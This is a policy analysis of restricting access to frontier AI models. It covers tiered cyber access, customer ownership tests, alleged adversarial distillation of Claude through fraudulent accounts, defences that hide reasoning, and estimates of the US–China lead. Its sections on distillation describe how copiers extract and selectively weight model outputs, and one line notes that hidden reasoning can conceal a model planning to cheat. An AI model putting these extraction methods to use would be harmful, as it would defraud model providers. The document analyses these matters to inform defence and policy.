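By October, Anthropic had adopted a similar approach. The table shows the three levels in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as of early December 2026. Glasswing members move to the highest level.

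| Level | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
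| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic also wants to know what the applicant does. A security firm applying for Red Team Access must show evidence such as a recognised testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

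Some conditions rely on applicants' own statements. Organisations seeking the two higher levels must declare that they run background checks on staff and control the devices staff use. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

A real organisation doing real security work can still fail Anthropic's vetting. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capability to another purpose, and whether a government could force the customer to hand over access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Fuchs's case raised the same worry about trusted partners.

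### Rules based on location and rules based on ownership

When deciding who gets ordinary commercial access, companies often start with the customer's location. They can easily check it from a billing address or internet connection, but a large customer can just as easily open an office elsewhere.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's military, but that list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases. The Atlantic Council notes that, for AI services, export law didn't extend restrictions on a parent company to its subsidiaries, so the sales were apparently legal.

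Google said it allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections, but not in China or Hong Kong. In June, OpenAI had suspended API users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation. Anthropic also restricts access in China and Hong Kong. In September 2025, it barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve.

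The two kinds of rule treat the same customers differently:

| Customer | Rule against customers in China | Rule against Chinese-owned customers |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Admitted | Refused |
| Shanghai office of a German carmaker | Refused | Admitted |
| Chinese researcher at a French university | Admitted | Admitted |
| Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that hides its owner | Admitted | Admitted until someone finds out |

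Ownership is a better test than location for keeping a model from a particular company, because moving an office doesn't change who controls the company. But location still matters when a government could force a customer to hand over access. For example, a German carmaker's staff in Shanghai work under Chinese law.

An ownership rule also has to specify how to count. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a customer in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company an indirect stake of

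$$0.6\times0.6=0.36$$

or 36 per cent. A rule that multiplies shares and draws the line at half would admit the customer, even though the Chinese company controls the holding company and, through it, the customer. A better rule would ask who has control at each step.

Spyware sellers have repeatedly set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid export controls. Drawing on that history, the Atlantic Council recommends that resellers and business customers disclose their ultimate owners, and that governments track the people who run restricted companies, since those people often reappear at new firms. These checks would catch a subsidiary that applied under its own name, but they would be less effective against a customer using false identities, which is how Anthropic says Alibaba gained access to its model Claude.

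These checks also burden honest customers. A start-up with several foreign investors would have to trace and document each one, and a Singapore firm with a Chinese majority owner might lose a tool it uses only for customer service. Refusing such a firm access makes more sense if the model can attack computer networks than if a competitor's model could replace it. An AI company could therefore check customers' location for ordinary models and demand proof of ownership only for restricted ones.

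### Choices in designing an access scheme

**Number of recipients.** Every additional recipient is another place where an outsider might get in. If each has a probability $q$ of letting one in during a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure among $n$ recipients is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure is about 5 per cent with 50 recipients, 18 per cent with 200 and 95 per cent with 3,000. The value of $q$ is only an illustration, and the Mythos breach shows that the number of recipients should include the developer's own suppliers. One failure could be permanent if the developer shares weights, so it should share them with very few recipients. It can give API access to thousands if it monitors them well enough to notice an intruder quickly.

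A short access list disadvantages those left off it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and a smaller competitor without access could lose business to them even if its staff were just as trustworthy.

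Anthropic's "managed service" rule can help more organisations without giving them all access to the model. An approved firm may use the model on a client's systems, but the client gets only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A small hospital could have its software checked without passing the identity and security tests itself, though it would have to pay the firm and trust it with the results.

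Requiring stricter proof of identity keeps out more impostors but favours established firms. To get Red Team Access, a small testing company without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Independent researchers can't get it, however skilled they are. Vincent Racaniello raised a similar objection to the bird flu plan. A scheme could reduce this disadvantage by letting an established organisation vouch for a newcomer and share responsibility for misuse.

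Security requirements add to the burden. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires a login method that protects against fake sign-in pages. This is a sensible precaution against stolen accounts, but volunteers who maintain free software must set it up without an IT department.

**Logging.** A developer that keeps no record of requests can't later investigate a suspicious user. Anthropic therefore requires most members to let it retain their data, and by default it wants people to be able to review automated warnings. However, the logs of a bank searching its own software may describe flaws it hasn't fixed yet, which makes the logs valuable to a thief. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones store the data on infrastructure they control. The need for human review has already excluded most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, which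 doesn't support it yet. The developer should keep detailed logs only as long as an investigation would need them, and limit which staff can read them.

**Removal.** A company can easily end API access, although a removed user keeps whatever they learned from earlier answers. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Immediate suspension is right when someone has stolen an account, but it could be disastrous for a power company that loses the model while fighting off an attack. Even a clerical error can cut off a whole organisation, because one with too many users at the higher levels loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. A better scheme would suspend the suspicious account first, leave the organisation's other users connected where that is safe, and give notice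 before removing anyone for a minor breach.

**Appeals.** Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days with stronger evidence and use its ordinary models in the meantime. Reapplying works when the problem is a missing certificate, but it helps much less when the company has judged that a country's laws or a firm's customers make access too risky, since the same company decides again on the same facts. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing, and such a body could also hear appeals. It would need to see the secret evidence without showing all of it to the applicant, because an impostor could use a full explanation to pass next time. Independent review would take staff and time, so the body could limit itself to removals and to refusals at the higher levels, where losing access harms honest users most.

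## How withheld knowledge gets out

Withheld knowledge can get out even if a developer vets every customer. Rivals can train on the developer's model's answers, hire its staff, steal its files or work out the knowledge for themselves. A defence against one of these may not stop the others.

### Copying from model answers

Distillation is the training of one model on another's answers. Companies commonly do this with their own models, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also counts it as authorised when an open model's licence permits it. The dispute is about competitors who collect a model's answers for distillation when its owner forbids it.

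In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, adds Anthropic's later allegation against Alibaba. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged | Main skills targeted |
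|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new version within 24 hours.

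The counts are a poor measure of how much the answers helped. If each of DeepSeek's exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, it collected 150 million, about a hundred-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which it says it trained its V3 model. That is too few to teach a model language or general facts, but it could be enough to teach particular skills, which take far fewer examples. A developer that copies another model's answers therefore gains most if it has already built a good model of its own.

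In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the same four developers, plus StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development work. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the American models' answers, but measuring how much those answers improved their own models would require training the same model with and without them.

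The best evidence that the practice is widespread comes from Chinese developers' own writing. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had moved from academic experiments into industry (published in the Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. These documents prove that people use American models' answers for training, but not that they committed the fraud Anthropic alleges.

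Distillation can reproduce selected skills of a leading model in a smaller, cheaper one, but not everything the leading model does, and the copier still needs computing power. It also does not reveal how the leading model was trained, so the copier has to return to that model for the next improvement. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

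Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. When the US Commerce Department raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that China's commerce ministry later said the charges of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis. An American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, including better engineering and data.

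Distillation itself is legal, and the Chinese position is strong on this point. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that Washington should punish the fraud used to get a model's answers, not the technique itself. He expects stopping the fraud would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. According to The Information, it topped a leading coding ranking, ahead of Claude Fable 5. A week later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his post, which described a platform for large-scale distillation but did not include the evidence.

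In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), several AI researchers called the accusation political or reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

Xian's dates omit Fable 5's first release on 9 June, three days before the US government's order took it offline. That was 36 days before K3's launch, which is still too short for developing such a model from scratch but long enough to add a final stage of training. Suppose K3 uses 50 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot had 10 billion tokens of copied answers. By the formula given earlier for training compute, one pass through them takes

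$$6\times(5\times10^{10})\times10^{10}=3\times10^{21}$$

operations. A thousand chips, each doing $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, would finish in about two hours. Collecting the answers would take much longer than training on them.

Tests by outsiders suggest that K3 did learn from Claude. Users have reported K3 introducing itself as Claude, though it could have picked that up from conversations posted online. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes stronger evidence from a study in which passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning were up to a million times easier to draw out of K3 than out of the next closest model. Ordinary web pages probably don't explain this, because the companies keep most of their models' reasoning hidden.

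These tests don't establish that Fable was the main source. Moonshot could have used answers from older Claude models, which Anthropic had accused it of collecting five months earlier. K3 also has a memory-saving design that Moonshot could not have learned from Claude's replies. Moonshot probably trained K3 partly on Claude's output, but the public evidence doesn't show how much that training contributed to its performance.

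Anthropic warns that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that K3's default behaviour matched Claude's on the paper's safety questions, as did the behaviour of Western frontier models other than Claude. But anyone who downloads K3's weights can train that behaviour away.

The accusations have continued. OpenAI traced the core of one campaign to people associated with Moonshot. That campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, too late to have shaped the first version of K3. In October The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had trained newer models on answers from GPT-6 Astra (*DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ*, 2026).

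### Hiding the reasoning

A student model that sees only that the answer to a long problem is 417 learns almost nothing about solving the next one. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) measured how much the teacher's reasoning adds by training small models on three kinds of material. These are the results for one with 1.5 billion parameters:

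| Training material | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 74.9% | 44.2% |
| Reasoning rewritten to hinder copying | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Final answer only | 6.1% | 10.4% |

The lowest scores probably overstate the protection. A model trained to reply with only a number may stop working through problems, even if it could before. Commercial models also explain their answers, so someone copying one sees more than the final answer.

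Hiding a model's reasoning protects less when its actions show how it did the task. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student model to complete tasks on websites by imitating a stronger teacher model. Removing the teacher's reasoning lowered the student's success rate only from 41.5 to 33.6 per cent. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 250 characters lowered it more, to 26.8 per cent, perhaps because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through.

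Many companies show customers a summary of the reasoning. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, found that students trained on summaries from commercial models still gained some ability. They also found that defences look stronger in tests than they should, because the tests assume that a copier treats every answer alike. A copier can instead concentrate on the most useful ones. If $\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the released model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $v(x,y)$ is that answer's value for training, the copier's best choice is to weight answers by

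$$\pi_{\text{eff}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a more selective copier. Suppose the owner has spoiled most of its answers, so that a fifth have a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0. With $\eta=2$, the useful fifth makes up about 65 per cent of what the student effectively learns from. In Allouah and colleagues' tests on mathematics, selective copying raised students' accuracy by roughly half against the best existing defences.

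Anthropic reported in October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the reasoning text that distillers extracted from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. It had made hidden reasoning harder to move between accounts, trained a filter to recognise extraction attempts and banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* and The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. At the reduced rate, distillers would need 10 to 100 months to collect as much reasoning as they used to collect in one.

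KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the company took these measurements itself, on its own platform, so they don't show whether copiers moved to other suppliers. According to TecnoAndroid, a study published on 30 September found that people could still extract reasoning from GPT-6 Astra. Copiers will go to the developer with the weakest defences, so developers have good reason to share warnings, as the three agencies recommend.

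Some of the burden of this protection falls on honest users. Anthropic says its filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, which could still mean almost 1,000 in every million. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, so an innocent customer may pay for a refusal. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that some programs will return errors until their developers rework them, and that the temporary fix can use many more tokens. Customers also can't check whether the reasoning they paid for was sound or just repeated itself.

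The agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. This could hurt an honest customer more than a refusal would, because a wrongly suspected hospital or bank might act on a worse answer without knowing it was worse. Companies should alter answers only for accounts where they have strong evidence of distillation.

When companies hide a model's reasoning, outside researchers lose evidence they can't easily replace, including signs that the model planned to cheat. Prominent early research on reasoning models used the visible reasoning of Google's Gemini, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google later hid it for fear of distillation. Companies can reduce this loss by giving raw reasoning to selected testers, as OpenAI did with METR, but other researchers still can't see it.

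### People who leave

A researcher can leave every file behind and still be very useful to a new employer. Suppose a laboratory tried twenty changes to a training method and kept three. Its code contains those three, but the researcher also remembers which seventeen failed and why. A rival that stole the code might spend months retrying the failed changes. The researcher also knows which results from small experiments held up in large models, how long to keep trying a promising idea that hasn't worked yet, and which former colleagues are worth hiring.

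The United States learned how hard it is to keep such knowledge from leaving when it tried to hold Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer who had helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance, alleging he had been a communist, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized about 800 kilograms of his books and papers and detained him for two weeks. They then ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years, partly so his knowledge would go out of date. He left in September 1955, during negotiations between Washington and Beijing over Americans held in China.

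Qian became the first head of China's missile research academy in 1956. Many of his first recruits were new graduates who had never worked on a rocket, and he taught them the basics himself. China tested a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970. Nobody can say how much of this was due to Qian, since the Soviet Union also supplied missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960. But the five-year wait had done little to reduce his value, because his ability to train engineers and organise a large programme had not aged as particular rocket designs had. Dan Kimball, a former under secretary of the US Navy, called Qian's removal the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

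AI companies also use waiting periods. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year. If computing needs keep halving every eight months, a year reduces them by a factor of $2^{12/8}$, or about 2.8. A departing researcher's best trick may therefore be worth much less by the end of the wait, though their judgement will lose value more slowly, as Qian's did. California, home to several leading developers, enforces almost no agreements that stop people joining a competitor.

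The better countermeasure is to give people reasons to stay, such as good pay, freedom to publish and secure immigration status. A government that drives out a foreign researcher over a weak suspicion may send a rival the expertise it was trying to protect. Companies can also limit how many people know all the parts of a secret method, though this slows their research.

### Theft

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, worked as a software engineer at Google on the machines it uses to train AI. In 2022 and 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal account. It covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one computer. Meanwhile, he founded a start-up in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

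In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count. His lawyers argued that documents open to thousands of employees could not be trade secrets. The jury disagreed, but such wide access is still a security weakness. Google discovered most of the copying only in December 2023, months after it happened.

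A prosecution can deter other employees who live where the court can try them. It doesn't retrieve the knowledge, and it would not have deterred the nuclear spies who fled or never expected to face trial. The public record does not show that Ding's start-up ever built the computer. The documents alone may not have been enough to build it, as with the centrifuge parts that Libya bought.

Weights require less skill from the thief than documents do, but their size makes them easier to guard. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at one byte per parameter. If the owner lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold it, copying the whole file would take 200 days. The same limit would not have stopped Ding, because two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes. To protect documents, a company has to restrict who can open them and watch for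 unusual copying.

The large size of a model's weights doesn't protect them once the owner has sent them to someone else. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. A week later someone posted the files on a public forum. Meta had limited who could receive the weights, but it shared them with too many people to keep them secret, since any one recipient could leak them.

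### Rediscovery: from o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. It withheld the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek previewed a similar model 69 days after o1's announcement. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement, DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 roughly matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

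OpenAI had the result before announcing it, so its lead in knowledge was longer than 130 days. DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, in February 2024. Its researchers were in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, able to use a hint that would have been little use to a weaker laboratory.

The announcement gave them several hints. OpenAI said that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that it improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It also printed a few examples of the raw reasoning. But simply knowing that the result was possible may have mattered as much, because it changes whether a search is worth paying for. Suppose a method would be worth \$100 million to a rival and a thorough search for it would cost \$40 million. If the rival thinks there is a probability $p$ that the search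 will succeed, its expected gain in millions of dollars is

$$100p-40$$

A rival that sees a 30% chance of success expects to lose \$10 million by looking for the result, so it doesn't look. After a competitor demonstrates the result, the rival's estimate might rise to 90%, which makes the expected gain \$50 million. The rival will then assign more people to the problem and be less likely to give up when early experiments fail.

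American officials say instead that DeepSeek copied American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that it distilled them from late 2024 to produce training data for R1. According to Just Security, OpenAI has also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees got around OpenAI's restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

The agencies' list is weak evidence about the first R1. Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which the agencies say DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, came out after January 2025, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out early enough, but these did not reason the way o1 did, and o1 is not on the list.

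DeepSeek's own experiment is better evidence on the main point. To make a version called R1-Zero, the company rewarded its V3 base model for correct answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during this training. When R1 came out, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, although conceding this was against OpenAI's commercial interest. Fedasiuk likewise attributes R1's advance mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

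Copying may still have helped R1 a little, by improving its starting point or its ordinary conversation. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it denies training R1 on copied OpenAI reasoning. Most likely, DeepSeek rediscovered the central method and any copied material played a smaller part.

An owner has few defences against rediscovery. It can say less about its results, particularly by leaving out which approach worked. It can also delay an announcement while it uses the method internally. But a company that wants customers has to release its model eventually, and rivals can then learn from the product what is possible.

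### Which route matters most for each form

The table ranks the routes from most to least important. The order is a judgement from the cases above, not a measurement.

| Form of knowledge | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Rediscovery | People | Theft | Model answers |
| Code | Theft | People | Rediscovery | Model answers |
| Weights | Theft, including leaks by recipients | Model answers, which allow partial imitation | Rediscovery, by training a comparable model | People |
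| Tacit knowledge | People | Rediscovery, through the rival's own practice | Theft | Model answers |

Rediscovery is the most important way ideas get out, because a strong rival can find one without any contact with the owner. The second is through people, who can explain an idea in a conversation. Theft matters more for code than for ideas because code is too long to memorise, although a former employee may be able to rebuild the important parts.

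A model's answers rank low as a source of withheld ideas and code because the model usually has little information about how its owner trained it. They could become a better source of tacit knowledge as models improve at AI research, because a customer could then ask the model why a training run was failing.

Only theft or a leak gives a rival the actual weights. But distillation is the more common danger for a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access to the public, because a rival can attempt it through the same service customers use.

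## Measuring how much time a restriction buys

Analysts usually measure lead time as the number of months between a leading developer's model reaching a test score and a rival's model matching it. This gap reflects everything that slows the rival, including a lack of money, so finding out how much one restriction added to it takes a second step.

### From test scores to months

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two gaps between a leader and a follower. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current score. Published figures nearly always give the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast. But an official who wants to know how long defenders have to prepare needs that forecast. If a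 rival lost half its chips, the forward-looking gap would lengthen immediately, but the backward-looking gap would not yet change.

Developers release models in steps, so even the backward-looking gap is hard to measure precisely. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That was above GPT-5 (150.0), which was more than eight months old, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. The uncertainty range on Kimi K2.6's score, 148.4 to 159.3, included both of those scores.

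When Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models in May 2026, the gap it found depended on how it defined catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model had been no better. To decide this, it refitted its index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the refits. By this lenient standard, the average gap was four months. It grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's main estimate to be strictly higher.

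The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore near the low end of the estimates the same data support.

The follower's release schedule also affects the answer. Suppose it brings out a model every $I$ months, and each one matches what the leader had $g$ months earlier. The gap is $g$ on release day and grows by a day every day until the next release, so on average it is

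$$\bar{G}=g+\frac{I}{2}$$

With $g=3$ and $I=4$, measuring only on release days gives three months, while averaging over every day, as Epoch AI does, gives five.

Most of the known errors make the gap look too small. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that some companies hosting open models run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

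The gap between release dates also understates the American lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies spend months testing a model before release, while Chinese developers use that time to keep improving theirs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. If American developers held their models back for longer, the gap between release dates would shrink even though their lead in the laboratory had not.

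### The estimates of 2026

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months for the period since January 2023. It has also found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The most detailed work on a single danger is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also let models attack simulated networks on their own. One of these networks has no active defenders and takes 32 steps to break, for which AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours.

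AISI's results can be compared with two others. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counted back to the first closed model with an equal or higher score. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, used its own set of tests.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
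| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, range of subjects | Frontier models as a group | About 8 months |

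The gap for GLM-5.2 doubles between the first row and the third. Long attacks probably show more of the difference between models than short tasks do, but AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its count the gap narrowed. It also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen.

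Later measurements show somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about 7 months on a visual reasoning test in September 2026, and 6 to 7 months on cyber skills in October, for GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at exploiting software flaws but was far behind the leading American models.

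In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that a gap of three to six months in September could grow to nine. The nine-month figure depends on the new restrictions having more effect, and the article gives no method for it. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In June the equivalent scores were 60 and 51, so the difference doubled from 9 points to 18. But Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added. The gap has probably widened since the summer, though nobody can yet measure it reliably.

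Other reports say the gap is at a record low. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October, put it at about 3 per cent. War on the Rocks cites 2.7 per cent, down from 17 per cent in 2023, from a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. A gap of a few per cent can still mean a long lag. GPT-5.5 scored only about 5 per cent higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement.

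### Which restriction caused the gap

Nobody can observe the gap that would have existed without a given restriction. The most developed attempt to estimate it comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, China should be about 13 months behind. The observed gap is six or seven months, so something must be closing about half of the expected gap. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months.

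If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, the expected gap in months for a leader with $R$ times the follower's computing power is

$$G=13\,\log_{16}R$$

Each doubling is then worth 3.25 months, and a ratio of 4 gives 6.5 months. This explains why 80,000 Hours says that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would. It also gives a testable prediction that the gap should grow by about three months if new rules halve Chinese developers' computing power.

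The figure for distillation is the weakest part. IFP calibrated it against scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1. ChinaTalk thinks followers gain somewhat more in total from staying close behind, because they also learn which methods work and can buy older training data cheaply. By contrast, in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) thinks that copied answers mostly supply starting material, and that the large gains come from later training in which a model earns rewards for answers a computer can check. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils from other models, and suspects that Chinese developers do so because it is cheaper than hiring experts. If that is right, cutting them off would cost them money at first but delay them much less later on.

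American policy is also not the only cause of the chip shortage. Chan, the Brookings researcher quoted earlier, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups lack computing power because of limited capital as well as export controls. Beijing has also told its companies to hold off buying one of NVIDIA's best chips, the H200, to protect Chinese chipmakers. And Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

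The IFP calculation has no separate term for withheld research, which is the restriction most of this subject is about. Its effect is mixed in with the others, but the causes should leave different traces:

| Cause of a wider gap | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fewer chips | The longest delays at developers that rent chips abroad, and weaker results in every subject |
| Defences against distillation | The longest delays at developers that copied most, with more damage in mathematics than in coding |
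| Withheld research | Worse results from the same computing power, then a sudden recovery at several developers once somebody publishes the method |

The defences should affect coding less because, as ChinaTalk points out, customers can still see a model's edits and commands. To isolate the effect of withheld research, an analyst would have to compare models trained with equal computing power, as Mertens and colleagues did for earlier models.

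### The delayed Chinese releases as a test

On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that Z.AI was behind schedule on its next main model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the American rule on renting chips, which took effect on 19 November, could push the release into early 2027 or later.

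The dates help separate the causes of the delays. A week-old rule can hardly explain why a model due in November was still in training, unless data centres had already started turning Chinese customers away. The first delay, of about a month, is therefore evidence that the safeguards work. The second delay, which had not happened yet, would be evidence about access to chips. Tom's Hardware attributes the changed schedule to reduced access to chips without separating the two delays.

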